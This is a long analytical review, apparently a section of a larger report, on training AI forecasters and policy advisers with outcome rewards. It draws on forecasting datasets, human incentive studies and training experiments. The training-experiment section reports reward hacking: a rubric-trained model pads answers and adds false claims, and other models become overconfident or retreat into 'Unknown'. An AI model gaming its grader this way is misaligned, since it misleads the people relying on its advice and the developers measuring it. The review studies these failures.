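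The short deadline also affects which skill the questions reward. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no, because large institutions are slow. About 71% of the whole set resolved to no. A forecaster can do well on many such questions by knowing that governments miss deadlines. An adviser should know that too, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the plan is good.

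Some of the starting texts covered long-run subjects. For 500 of them, the researchers used explanations of revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. But every resulting question had to resolve by 31 December 2025. Bosse and colleagues list clear and timely resolution among the primary qualities they want in a question, and relevance to decisions and varied horizons among the secondary ones. They point out that relevance depends on who is deciding, which is a fair reason for a general test to rank it lower. That reason is weaker for a training set for political advisers, because its builders know more about who will be deciding.

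### Why past events don't provide long horizons

The questions have short horizons, even though developers mostly train on events that are already over. A developer could take a question from 2010 about the following ten years and look up the answer today.

But the model's training text already covers those ten years. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this the knowledge cutoff problem, after the date at which a model's training text ends. If the model has memorized the outcome, it can earn the reward without searching or reasoning, so the reward does little to improve either skill. The outcome therefore has to fall after the cutoff.

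Moving the forecast date further back doesn't help. Suppose a model has a cutoff at the end of 2025, and a developer asks it to imagine that it is 2016 and predict energy investment up to the end of 2026. The question covers almost eleven years, but the model already knows about all but the last of them. In practice,

longest real horizon ≈ date of training − knowledge cutoff.

For *AlphaBet*, the base model came out in late July 2025 and the training forecasts run from August 2025 to the end of February 2026, a window of seven months. A real ten-year horizon would require a model with no data from the past ten years. Developers can lengthen the window by using older models, but Lee and colleagues point out that these are less capable and lack recent background knowledge. Paleka and colleagues observe that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the window also tends to be shorter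 for new models.

A narrow window also means that all the questions come from the same few months, so the model may learn habits that suit only that period. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and then does badly in a downturn. Similarly, a model trained only on questions from a period when gas was cheap would be poorly prepared for a winter in which a government is considering a price cap.

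Some long-dated questions resolve early, but training on them can teach a model that long-dated questions always come true. For example, the question of whether a large energy company will go bankrupt before 2036 could be answered yes by 2026, but it couldn't be answered no until 2036. If it appears with an answer in a 2026 training set, that answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one older dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. This rule is sensible, but it excludes almost every question with a distant deadline.

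Developers could also wait for slow questions to resolve, but a model would then have to wait a decade to learn from a ten-year question. Chandak and colleagues rejected waiting as too slow even for ordinary news events. For one experiment they gathered 20,000 resolved Manifold questions with a reasonable amount of trading, and the set had to cover five years because many of these questions resolve slowly. Training on events in the order they happened doesn't help either, because a model that has just learned January's outcomes uses them to forecast February, so it practises looking only a short way ahead.

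All of this explains why none of these training sets scores a real ten-year forecast, but not why the median horizon is only 8 days. A seven-month window leaves room for horizons of several months, so the median also depends on which questions Polymarket offers and which forecast dates the developers use. The 90-day limit in *Do Your Own Research* and the December deadline at FutureSearch were also choices. A developer could start training an adviser on six-month questions now.

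A few researchers have used or proposed questions that take longer to resolve. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on questions with deadlines as late as 2028, but since the outcomes are unknown, they could check only whether the model's forecasts were consistent with each other. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring an early forecast against a later, better-informed one. This would allow questions without clear resolution criteria, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching, but the later forecast would also be a judgment that could be wrong.

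### The energy cap goes through the filters

The near-term forecast passes most easily. Whether January inflation will exceed 3% suits *Future-as-Label* and FutureSearch, and it suits Polymarket if enough people bet on it. But it would fail OpenForesight's rules, which exclude yes-or-no questions, and asking for the exact figure would fail because the answer is a number. A question about which minister will announce the cap would do better. (Chandak and colleagues did add about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to the final training mix.)

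A question about the cap's effect does not qualify for training because it never resolves. A conditional question could qualify, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% if parliament approves the cap by December, but its answer would not isolate the cap's effect. Bosse and colleagues consider conditional questions perhaps the most promising extension of their work, and their question set already includes at least one, about what American states would do with national parks during a government shutdown.

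A question about the cap's ten-year effect on investment fails because its date is too far off. From an article about that effect, a pipeline might instead produce a question about whether a particular energy company will cut its spending plans by 31 December. A question about how to weigh poor households against future taxpayers fails the validity check because it has no single correct answer of three words or fewer, but one about whether parliament will pass the cap would be accepted. Asking whether price is the right problem also fails the validity check for that reason, while asking whether the government will announce an insulation programme by March would pass.

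Each part that fails has a related question that passes, usually about who will do what by when. Replacing one with the other looks a lot like recasting, except that the people who build the dataset make the switch and the model sees only the result. After training on thousands of such examples, a model might start recasting questions itself, or it might just get better at predicting ministers' announcements.

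### From practice to behaviour

An audit of training questions can't settle which of these happens, because it covers what a model was trained on and not how it will answer. Before these 52,183 questions, OpenForecaster was trained on a large amount of other text, presumably including plenty about fairness and public debt, and it may still use that material well. The audit also lacks a proper baseline. Measuring exactly how far questions that resolve quickly and clearly are over-represented would require a representative sample of what politicians ask their advisers, and the five-part energy answer is only an illustration.

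There is some evidence that practice on short horizons carries over to slightly longer ones. *AlphaBet* compares a model trained on several forecast dates per event with one trained on a single date per event. The extra dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 on forecasts made within three days of the close, and by 0.072 on those made more than 14 days before it. The gain was largest at this longer range even though the model had relatively little practice there, with half of all training forecasts made 8 days or less before the close. The comparison covers only weeks, so it doesn't show whether the benefit extends to outcomes that take years, such as the investment effects of an energy cap.

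## Studies of people scored on measurable results

Forecasters have competed under scoring rules for years, and employers have long paid staff for work they can count, so researchers have been able to study which questions people choose and how they treat unrewarded work. These studies test the same worries about selection and neglect on real human behaviour, but they can't show how a language model will behave.

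### Rigor and relevance

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and are ranked by how accurate their probabilities turn out to be. Tetlock, who made such tournaments famous, also criticizes them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most to long-run policy may take decades to resolve, while questions about early signs resolve quickly but may have little to do with the long-run outcome.

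Their subject is existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, where the trade-off is especially harsh. The energy cap involves a milder trade-off between inflation in January and investment over ten years.

Karger and colleagues want tournaments to include both short-run and long-run questions. To connect the two, they suggest asking about clusters of early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other signs, so that it adds new information. For questions that no event will settle in time, they propose reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's judgments.

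They also propose a way to rate an early question. Forecasters say how likely the long-run outcome would be if the answer were yes, and how likely if it were no. The rating is the gap between the two average forecasts, divided by how much the forecasters still disagree in each case. In one of their examples, the long-run outcome is a catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. A useful early question is whether AI will score above 70% on a certain set of programming problems by 2030, while a useless one is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series.

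Both of these questions resolve by 2030, and nobody would argue about the answers. Some quick, clear questions are far more relevant than others, so the trade-off is only a tendency. However, the paper is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. Karger and Tetlock later helped test part of the proposal.

### How much an answer would tell you

The test used the *value of information*, which measures how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change belief about a more important question. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that energy investment will fall over the next ten years, and is considering three questions that will resolve by March.

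| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of lower investment if yes | Chance of lower investment if no | Value of information | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the largest energy companies cut their spending plans? | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.086 | 13% |
| Will January inflation exceed 3%? | 70% | 43% | 33% | 0.004 | 0.7% |
| Will a major energy company go bankrupt? | 1% | 90% | 39.5% | 0.006 | 0.8% |

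To get the fifth column, take the adviser's old belief b and the new belief a that would follow from an answer. The size of the change is

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

For the first question, a yes raises the adviser's forecast from 40% to 60%, a change of 0.081, and a no lowers it to 20%, a change of 0.092. The two answers are equally likely, so the value of information is the average, 0.086. This is also how much learning the answer would improve the adviser's expected log score on the ten-year question. The maximum is 0.673, the gain from learning the ten-year outcome itself.

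Bankruptcy would change the adviser's mind more than anything else in the table, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth little. Inflation is uncertain enough to ask about, but neither answer would change the adviser's mind much.

A forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would rank these questions very differently, with bankruptcy first. The expected loss for an honest forecast is 0.01 on bankruptcy, 0.21 on inflation and 0.25 on spending plans, so the most informative question also has the highest expected loss. Any question with a nearly certain answer has a low expected loss but teaches little, because everyone already expects the answer. Choosing questions for an easy score therefore limits how useful the answers can be.

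### Asking experts what would change their minds

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions with a high value of information about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They ran the project in several stages between May 2022 and October 2023, starting with interviews of about an hour each with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI or existential risk.

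Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. They usually worked through three dates, with each event leading to the next. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows the probability of an event and the probability of the final outcome if that event happens. Interviewees knew that the best questions would earn $1,000.

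Experts tend to describe their worries loosely, so a separate team turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee feared that AI would exclude many people from an important part of public life. The resulting question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have done one of several specific things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

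Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, made quick judgments on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set for more careful forecasts, which took about 20 minutes per question. They ultimately compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, using ratings from seven or eight forecasters for each.

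Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that this could easily be chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The two lowest-rated popular questions, about AI playing chess and AI making films, scored 0.00% of the maximum.

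The interview questions had deadlines and written resolution rules, just as the popular questions did, which is evidence against the idea that resolvability itself makes questions uninformative. A better explanation is how people choose which resolvable questions to ask. McCaslin and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms mostly aim for accurate predictions and let users pick the questions they like, so it is not surprising that a deliberate search found more informative ones.

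### How far to trust the ninefold gap

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The highest-rated question for 2030, about AI locking people out of public life, scored 3.55% of the maximum, largely because of one forecaster who thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question scored 25% of the maximum for that forecaster. It averaged about 0.5% for the other seven, still more than any popular question scored.

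After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no two individual questions differed significantly. The interview questions also had an advantage because most had done well in an earlier screening round that included the same eight forecasters, while the researchers chose the popular questions mainly for their number of users. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the interviews from that of the screening.

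The ratings are guesses about future changes of mind. Forecasters often struggled at first to give conditional probabilities that were consistent with each other. One reader doubted that an alarming incident would raise the risk of extinction, since it might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that in another of its projects, a similar group said their estimates would fall after incidents that killed many people. The direction of an update can therefore depend on the wording of the question.

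Such questions would be difficult to use in AI training. The forecasters answered in 2023, so a question resolving by 2030 could take up to seven years to resolve, which is too long for a developer with *AlphaBet*'s seven-month window. Some questions would also be hard for a verifier to settle, such as one about dangerous viruses that depends on what a panel of scientists will believe.

Questions that take longer to resolve may be more informative. The researchers separately surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, and these experts rated the questions for 2050 to 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030 (5.9% of the maximum against 0.63%, p = .043). The superforecasters rated the two sets almost equally, at 1.5% and 1.2%. With groups this small it is hard to tell which is right, but if the experts are, a developer loses little information by requiring clear resolution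 and a lot by requiring fast resolution.

### Better forecasters answer more questions

Forecasters can improve their Brier scores by avoiding uncertain questions, so the top-ranked forecasters might simply be those who skip the most questions. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) examined whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. It extended a statistical model of forecasting ability to include the questions each person chose as well as the probabilities they gave.

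Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. The model also estimated people's ability better when it used their choice of questions as well as their forecasts.

This doesn't fit the idea that people succeed by answering a few easy questions. They may still avoid hard ones, though, since someone can answer 200 questions and skip the 20 hardest. We also can't tell from the number of answers whether the questions mattered to anyone. The most likely explanation is that keen forecasters work harder and answer more questions, in which case their enthusiasm outweighs any incentive the scoring rule gives them to skip some.

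### What a number does to the reader

Bias towards what can be quantified may also come from readers of the advice. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, testing whether people give extra weight to information presented as a number.

In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. Everyone saw the same options, but the researchers randomly varied which quality appeared as a number and which appeared in words, symbols or a bar chart. If the format made no difference, both groups would make the same choices.

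| Option | Chosen when its strength was a number | Chosen when its weakness was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating but a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Employee with more potential but less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Job candidate better at a maths game but worse at one about angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| New park with more benefit to the community but lower efficiency | 84.1% | 75.0% |
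| Charity with better finances but a weaker culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*. In the employee experiment, the effect remained even when they told people exactly what the words meant, for instance that "almost certain" was 95%. Numbers distorted the choice only when one quality was given in numbers and the other in words. People chose the employee with more potential 27.9% of the time when both qualities were in numbers and 32.7% of the time when both were in words, a difference small enough to be chance.

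In the job candidate experiment, participants were paid a bonus that depended on how well the person they hired did in a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted quiz results better than angles scores did, so participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6% less than those who saw the maths score as a number. In the charity experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, the researchers donated a dollar to whichever charity each person picked.

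The researchers think numbers have this effect because they are easy to compare. In the park experiment, some people saw scores that were hard to compare, such as 51/68 instead of 75/100. Their preference for the numbered quality disappeared, and their choices moved slightly the other way (72.7% against 78.4%). People who felt comfortable with numbers showed a stronger effect, but actual mathematical skill made no clear difference. In a restaurant experiment, people judged cost about equally important whether or not it appeared as a number, so they probably weren't treating the number as a sign of what mattered.

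The memo on the energy cap gives inflation a 70% chance of exceeding 3% but discusses future taxpayers in a paragraph of prose. The experiments suggest that a reader would give the forecast too much weight, even if the adviser handled both parts equally well. No participant was a head of government with staff to argue the other side, and the options were much simpler than a national energy policy. But the effect appeared in so many different settings that it would be surprising if politicians were immune.

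### Paying doctors for some of their work

The best evidence on neglect comes from medicine. In 2004 Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework began basing up to a quarter of family doctors' income on quality targets. In 2011 Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues examined what happened to care the scheme did not reward, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*.

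The researchers followed 42 activities in 148 English practices, using the records of 653,500 patients. The scheme paid for 23 of the activities but not the other 19. The activities included measurements, such as blood pressure, and prescribing. The researchers calculated how each activity had been improving in the three years to spring 2003, projected that trend forward, and compared it with what doctors did under the scheme.

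In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities rose above their projected levels. The gains ranged from 1.2% to 37.7%, and the four largest all involved recording whether patients smoked. The unrewarded activities as a group stayed at their projected levels. Evaluators at that point would have found large benefits and no sign of neglect.

By the third year, measurement activities that the scheme did not reward had fallen 5.6% below their projected level overall, and seven of the nine were significantly below theirs. Unrewarded prescribing was also below trend overall, though results for individual drugs varied widely. Doran and colleagues concluded that the scheme had probably caused small harms to other care in achieving its gains. The multitask model predicts this trade-off when two jobs compete for the same hours.

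"Below trend" here means that care in both unrewarded groups still improved between the first and third years, but more slowly than the old trend implied. A developer who compared an adviser before and after training could miss this kind of neglect, because the unscored part of its work might improve a little when it would otherwise have improved a lot.

The findings depend on the projection of earlier trends, because the scheme began everywhere at once and left no practices for comparison. The researchers agreed, in a reply to critics of *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, that a trial would have been better, but argued that comparing trends was the best method available. They had also tested the method by using the first two years of data to predict the third, and found only small errors. Still, six of the 23 rewarded activities were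 below projection by the third year of the scheme. Doctors had a financial incentive to keep those up, so some of the earlier trends were probably too steep to last, and part of the shortfall in unrewarded care may have the same cause.

The scheme also differs from outcome scoring in what it rewarded. Most of its 76 clinical targets concerned what doctors did, such as taking a measurement, and only ten concerned results, such as controlled blood pressure. The study was also limited to care that could be found in the records, and all 19 unrewarded activities appeared there. It could not measure whether unrecorded care, such as listening carefully to a frightened patient, suffered more than recorded care or not at all.

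### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

If scoring had led forecasters towards questions that are easy to check but useless, the result would be many accurate forecasts and few better decisions. A forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold made roughly this criticism in 2026. The forecaster estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had put close to $100 million into forecasting, and urged them to stop. The forecaster argued that charities had got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria, while forecasting had no comparable record of improving decisions. In the forecaster's view, it mostly *felt* productive because it is an enjoyable game in which people get to be right.

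The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions, but that confidentiality prevented the institute from publishing most of the evidence, so it had shown case studies to its funders instead. The chief executive also argued that the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is equally hard to measure, but shared many of the critic's concerns and was unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact in future.

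One participant in the discussion objected that showing a forecast influenced a policy or a career does not show that it improved the choice. Another wondered whether leaders of organizations outside AI had ever spent time thinking up forecasts that would help them. If they hadn't, the field's poor record might reflect a fixable shortage of good questions.

The critic makes a strong case that evidence is missing. The case is weaker as evidence that scoring causes bias, because even accurate forecasts on good questions would change nothing if decision makers ignored them. A simpler explanation for many of the trivial questions, such as those about basketball players or the price of bitcoin in five minutes, is that people enjoy betting on them and would probably do so under any scoring rule.

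### Can AI write the questions?

The conditional-trees method was laborious, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could help to write or filter questions. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that no benchmark tests the ability to work out what to ask, and that leading models still struggle to write clear questions on complex topics. The company also has a commercial interest here, and the essay ends by promoting one of its services.

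The claim rests on an informal trial described in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025). Adler, who heads a question team, asked four chatbots for questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT's questions tended to be about United Nations action, which Russia can usually veto. Gemini's relied on someone knowing the exact number of casualties, and Claude's used a 50% threshold for sanctions without specifying how to measure them. Grok's could often be resolved only long after the fighting ended. Adler writes such questions for a living and admits a stake in the result.

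The trial has no scores and no human drafts for comparison, and the models are now about a year old. A single prompt is also probably a poor test, since FutureSearch's pipeline kept only about one in nine of its AI-written questions. Still, three of Adler's four complaints are that the questions were too hard to resolve or would resolve too late, which is not what one would expect from models strongly biased towards whatever is easy to check.

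### From people to models

Quantification fixation, the tendency to overweight numbers, applies most directly to AI advisers because people still read their memos. It also strengthens the suspicion that training on approval alone could teach a model to supply numbers, since the people rating its answers may overweight them too.

The lesson about choosing questions also applies to models, since somebody has to pick the questions they forecast. It is harder to apply at scale, because McCaslin and colleagues needed 24 interviews to produce 75 questions, and OpenForesight has 52,183. A language model could estimate the value of information for that many questions by forecasting the slow question under each possible answer to the fast one. After the fast question resolved, developers could check whether the model changed its forecast as much as it had predicted, but they wouldn't know whether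 the change was right until the slow question resolved.

Merkle and colleagues' finding is much less reassuring for models. People may answer a hard question out of curiosity or pride, even if it hurts their average score. Training on scores doesn't give a model those motives, so a model that can choose its own claims may avoid hard questions more than people do.

The findings on doctors are the hardest to apply to AI models. Doctors knew which activities paid, whereas training can change a model's answers even if the model has no information about what was rewarded. Doctors also had professional standards that a year of bonuses could not erase, which may be why unrewarded care held up at first. The unscored part of a model's answers could get worse sooner, or training could improve it, whereas paying doctors to record smoking would never improve their other care.

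## Training experiments: does the unscored part improve, stall or decline?

When Britain's family doctors were paid a bonus for some of their work, they did part of the rest less well. Researchers can test for the same effect in language models, under better control, by training copies of one model with different rewards and then testing every copy on work that some of the rewards did not cover. So far they have done this with maths problems, medical questions, news forecasts, web searches and computer code. None of the experiments described here involved training a political adviser or measuring value judgments, so they are only indirect evidence about how training would affect an adviser's passage on future taxpayers.

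### Training on maths, testing on conversation

Developers usually apply verifiers to maths and reward models to chat, so the two kinds of training usually differ in both the questions and the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately. The study used copies of a small base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm.

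Some copies of the model were trained on competition maths, others on short-answer questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, and others on open-ended requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came either from a verifier, which checked only the final answer, or from a reward model, which graded the whole response without access to the correct answer.

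The researchers then gave every copy a maths test and two tests of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both conversation tests, a judge model compares the copy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is how often the judge prefers the copy's answers.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
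| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every copy improved at maths by a similar amount, but their conversation scores varied widely. Copies trained with a verifier scored between 30 and 35 on AlpacaEval, whichever questions they practised on. More verifier training probably wouldn't have helped much, because an existing model trained this way on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3. Copies trained with a reward model scored steadily higher as their prompts became more open-ended.

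The model's conversation score rose from 4.3 to about 30 after maths training with a verifier, but much of that gain probably came from the model learning to give an answer and stop. The starting model hit the length limit on a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers, compared with 3% after training.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the training on a small Llama model that already worked as an assistant. Training with a verifier, which scores only checkable answers, raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to about 23 and left its Arena-Hard score within about a point of the original 26. Training on chat with a reward model raised the two scores to 35.1 and 45.9. Training with a verifier therefore left conversational ability roughly unchanged in a model that could already hold a conversation.

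They did find one possible decline when they trained the best conversational copy further on maths with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. Further training on many subjects instead of maths barely changed either score. A model with good open-ended answers has more room to decline, but a drop on one of two tests, after one of two kinds of training, is weak evidence that it declines much.

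The high scores in the bottom rows also need some caution. The reward model's grades and the judges' verdicts both reflect which answers seem preferable, so those copies trained on something close to the test. A different judge gave lower scores but the same ranking. This makes the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't show that the winning answers contain better advice.

Skills also carried over from chat to maths. The copy trained on chat scored almost as well on the maths test as the copy trained on maths, though fewer than one in twenty of its prompts concerned maths. Training on half chat and half maths kept the maths gains and most of the conversational ones. A developer could probably avoid a stall by mixing in open-ended questions, if someone can grade the answers well.

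### When a checklist leaves things out

One way to grade open-ended answers is with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question, each worth some points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a model on medical and science questions. During training, another language model checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share of the available points that the answer earned.

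Afterwards, three stronger models compared the medical answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions that the researchers did not use in training.

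| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This is a real decline, since most of the qualities ended up below their level in the starting model. The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a particular fact or a warning to see a doctor. Those criteria carried 90.2% of the points, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing all the ways an answer can mislead or wander off the subject is much harder than listing facts that a good answer should mention.

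Suppose a rubric for the energy memo has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine are for content, such as a mention of household debt or an estimate of the cap's cost, and the tenth is for making no false statements. A careful memo that covers four topics without a mistake scores 5. A memo three times as long that covers seven topics and gets two facts wrong scores 7, so training makes the longer memo more likely. A third mistake would not lower its score, because it has already lost the only point for accuracy. Rambling doesn't lower the score either, because none of the criteria cover it.

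The trained model behaved much like this. Its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. As answers to the same question met more of the content criteria, they also tended to get longer and include more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims, not from less care with each one.

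The decline therefore happened because the model had room to add material that earned points. Competition for space can't explain it, since the model was free to write more and did. If a developer rewarded a model for every correct forecast in a memo on the energy cap, the passage on future taxpayers might stay word for word but be hard to find among twenty predictions.

Using a stronger grading model roughly halved the loss in overall quality. With a weaker grader, a growing share of the newly earned points went to criteria that all three strong judges agreed the answer had not met. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The stronger grader kept it between 15% and 21%. Some loss in quality remained because the list of criteria was incomplete, even though the stronger grader applied it correctly.

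The judges in this experiment were language models, and their instructions may have made the overall loss look larger. The researchers told them to score a response that lists many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the training produced. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each main condition and did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would prevent the decline. Losses were much smaller on HealthBench, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on which questions people ask.

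### What practice at forecasting improved

Both of those experiments used rewards that give no credit for honest uncertainty. Chandak and colleagues instead trained OpenForecaster to forecast with a reward that scored its stated probabilities, then tested whether this helped on other tasks. Its calibration improved on all three standard tests they used, which were unrelated to predicting the news and covered short factual questions, graduate-level science questions and exam questions from many subjects.

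This spillover is useful in an adviser, because a model with well-calibrated confidence can warn the head of government when its account of past price caps is unreliable. But every question in the three tests had a correct answer, so the result doesn't extend to how the model weighs the interests of poor households against those of future taxpayers.

The researchers checked forecasts up to 2028 for contradictions, such as giving a higher probability to two things both happening than to one of them happening. They measured inconsistency by how much a bettor could earn from the contradictions and by a statistical measure of their size. The main text of the paper reports improvements of 44% and 19% on these measures, but the detailed results in its appendix show only 15% and 4%. The smaller figures are safer to use because the appendix breaks them down into ten checks.

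On the betting measure, nine of the ten checks improved. The exception was one of the simplest, that the chance of something happening and the chance of it not happening should add up to 100%. OpenForecaster's violations of this rule were 46% larger than before training. Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy, because forecasts about ten years of energy investment can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

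Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that forecasting practice improves judgment in general. They trained one copy of a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 questions with short answers, such as names. They then tested both copies on new short-answer questions, where answering "Unknown" with no confidence earns zero. Short-answer practice improved the score from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes-or-no practice improved it only to 0.004. Short-answer practice alone did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

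The two sets of questions also came from different sources, so the format may not be the whole explanation. Still, each copy improved mainly on the kind of forecasting question it had practised. If practice on yes-or-no questions carries over poorly to questions answered with a name, practice on inflation forecasts may carry over far less to arguments about public debt. Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their work because it was unclear how to grade them.

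### Learning to say "I don't know"

An adviser can also become less useful by committing to answers too readily or by refusing to commit, depending partly on how it is scored. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, their model became so overconfident that its probability score fell below zero, which is worse than never answering. The model rewarded on the probability score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

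The second result follows from the arithmetic. Under the probability score, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero earned by giving up. Adding the reward for accuracy raises this to 0.11. With the combined reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and its forecasts improved. The vague answers were therefore a result of using the probability score alone, and the developers could correct the problem once they noticed it.

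Ordinary verifiers encourage guessing. They usually give no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared released models on factual questions. A standard assistant with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a related model trained on checkable answers left 63. On questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

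However, a third version, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model and not from a verifier's scores, left only 76 unanswered. Most of the change at this size therefore didn't require outcome rewards. Calibration got worse in a smaller family of models but improved considerably between DeepSeek's ordinary model and the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Still, a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the near disappearance of "I don't know". That is sometimes the most valuable answer an adviser can give, for example when asked about the effects of a price cap in ten years' time.

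### Scoring advice by what happens next

A forecaster's reward depends on its own prediction, but an adviser's could depend on whether the person or model it advises succeeds. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward to train small models to write advice for larger ones. The larger model reads the advice and tries a task, and the adviser's reward depends on the result. Nobody grades the advice, and the larger model is not trained.

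In a test on tax calculations, advice from an untrained adviser lowered the larger model's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. After training, the adviser raised it to 76.8%. The same adviser also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger model not used in the adviser's training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set contained only 25 tax cases, but the method also helped with translation and fixing software.

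Asawa and colleagues describe the advice as vague before training and clear and actionable afterwards. They give examples but did not measure the change. In one example, a model has to fix a software bug. The untrained adviser gives a four-step plan, from finding the relevant code to testing the fix, and a sample solution. The trained adviser gives a single command to search for the code.

That advice is less vague but much narrower. The reward favoured fixes that took fewer steps, and the adviser could speak again after every five actions, so one good next step was often enough. A head of government reading a single memo would need much more than the next step.

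In the experiment, outcome rewards also taught advisers things that nobody had told them. In one task, the larger model wrote reviews for five people, each of whom secretly wanted a particular length. The adviser learned these preferences from the scores alone, even when its instructions did not mention length, although this took longer. Scoring the result of advice can thus improve any part of the advice that affects the result, whereas scoring a forecast improves the forecast and changes the rest of the advice only as a side effect.

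Asawa and colleagues found no loss on other tests, such as general maths problems. This is weaker evidence against neglect than it sounds, because they were testing the larger model, whose weights had not changed, with advice from an adviser trained for something else. The result shows that a capable model can ignore irrelevant advice, but not whether the adviser had become worse at anything.

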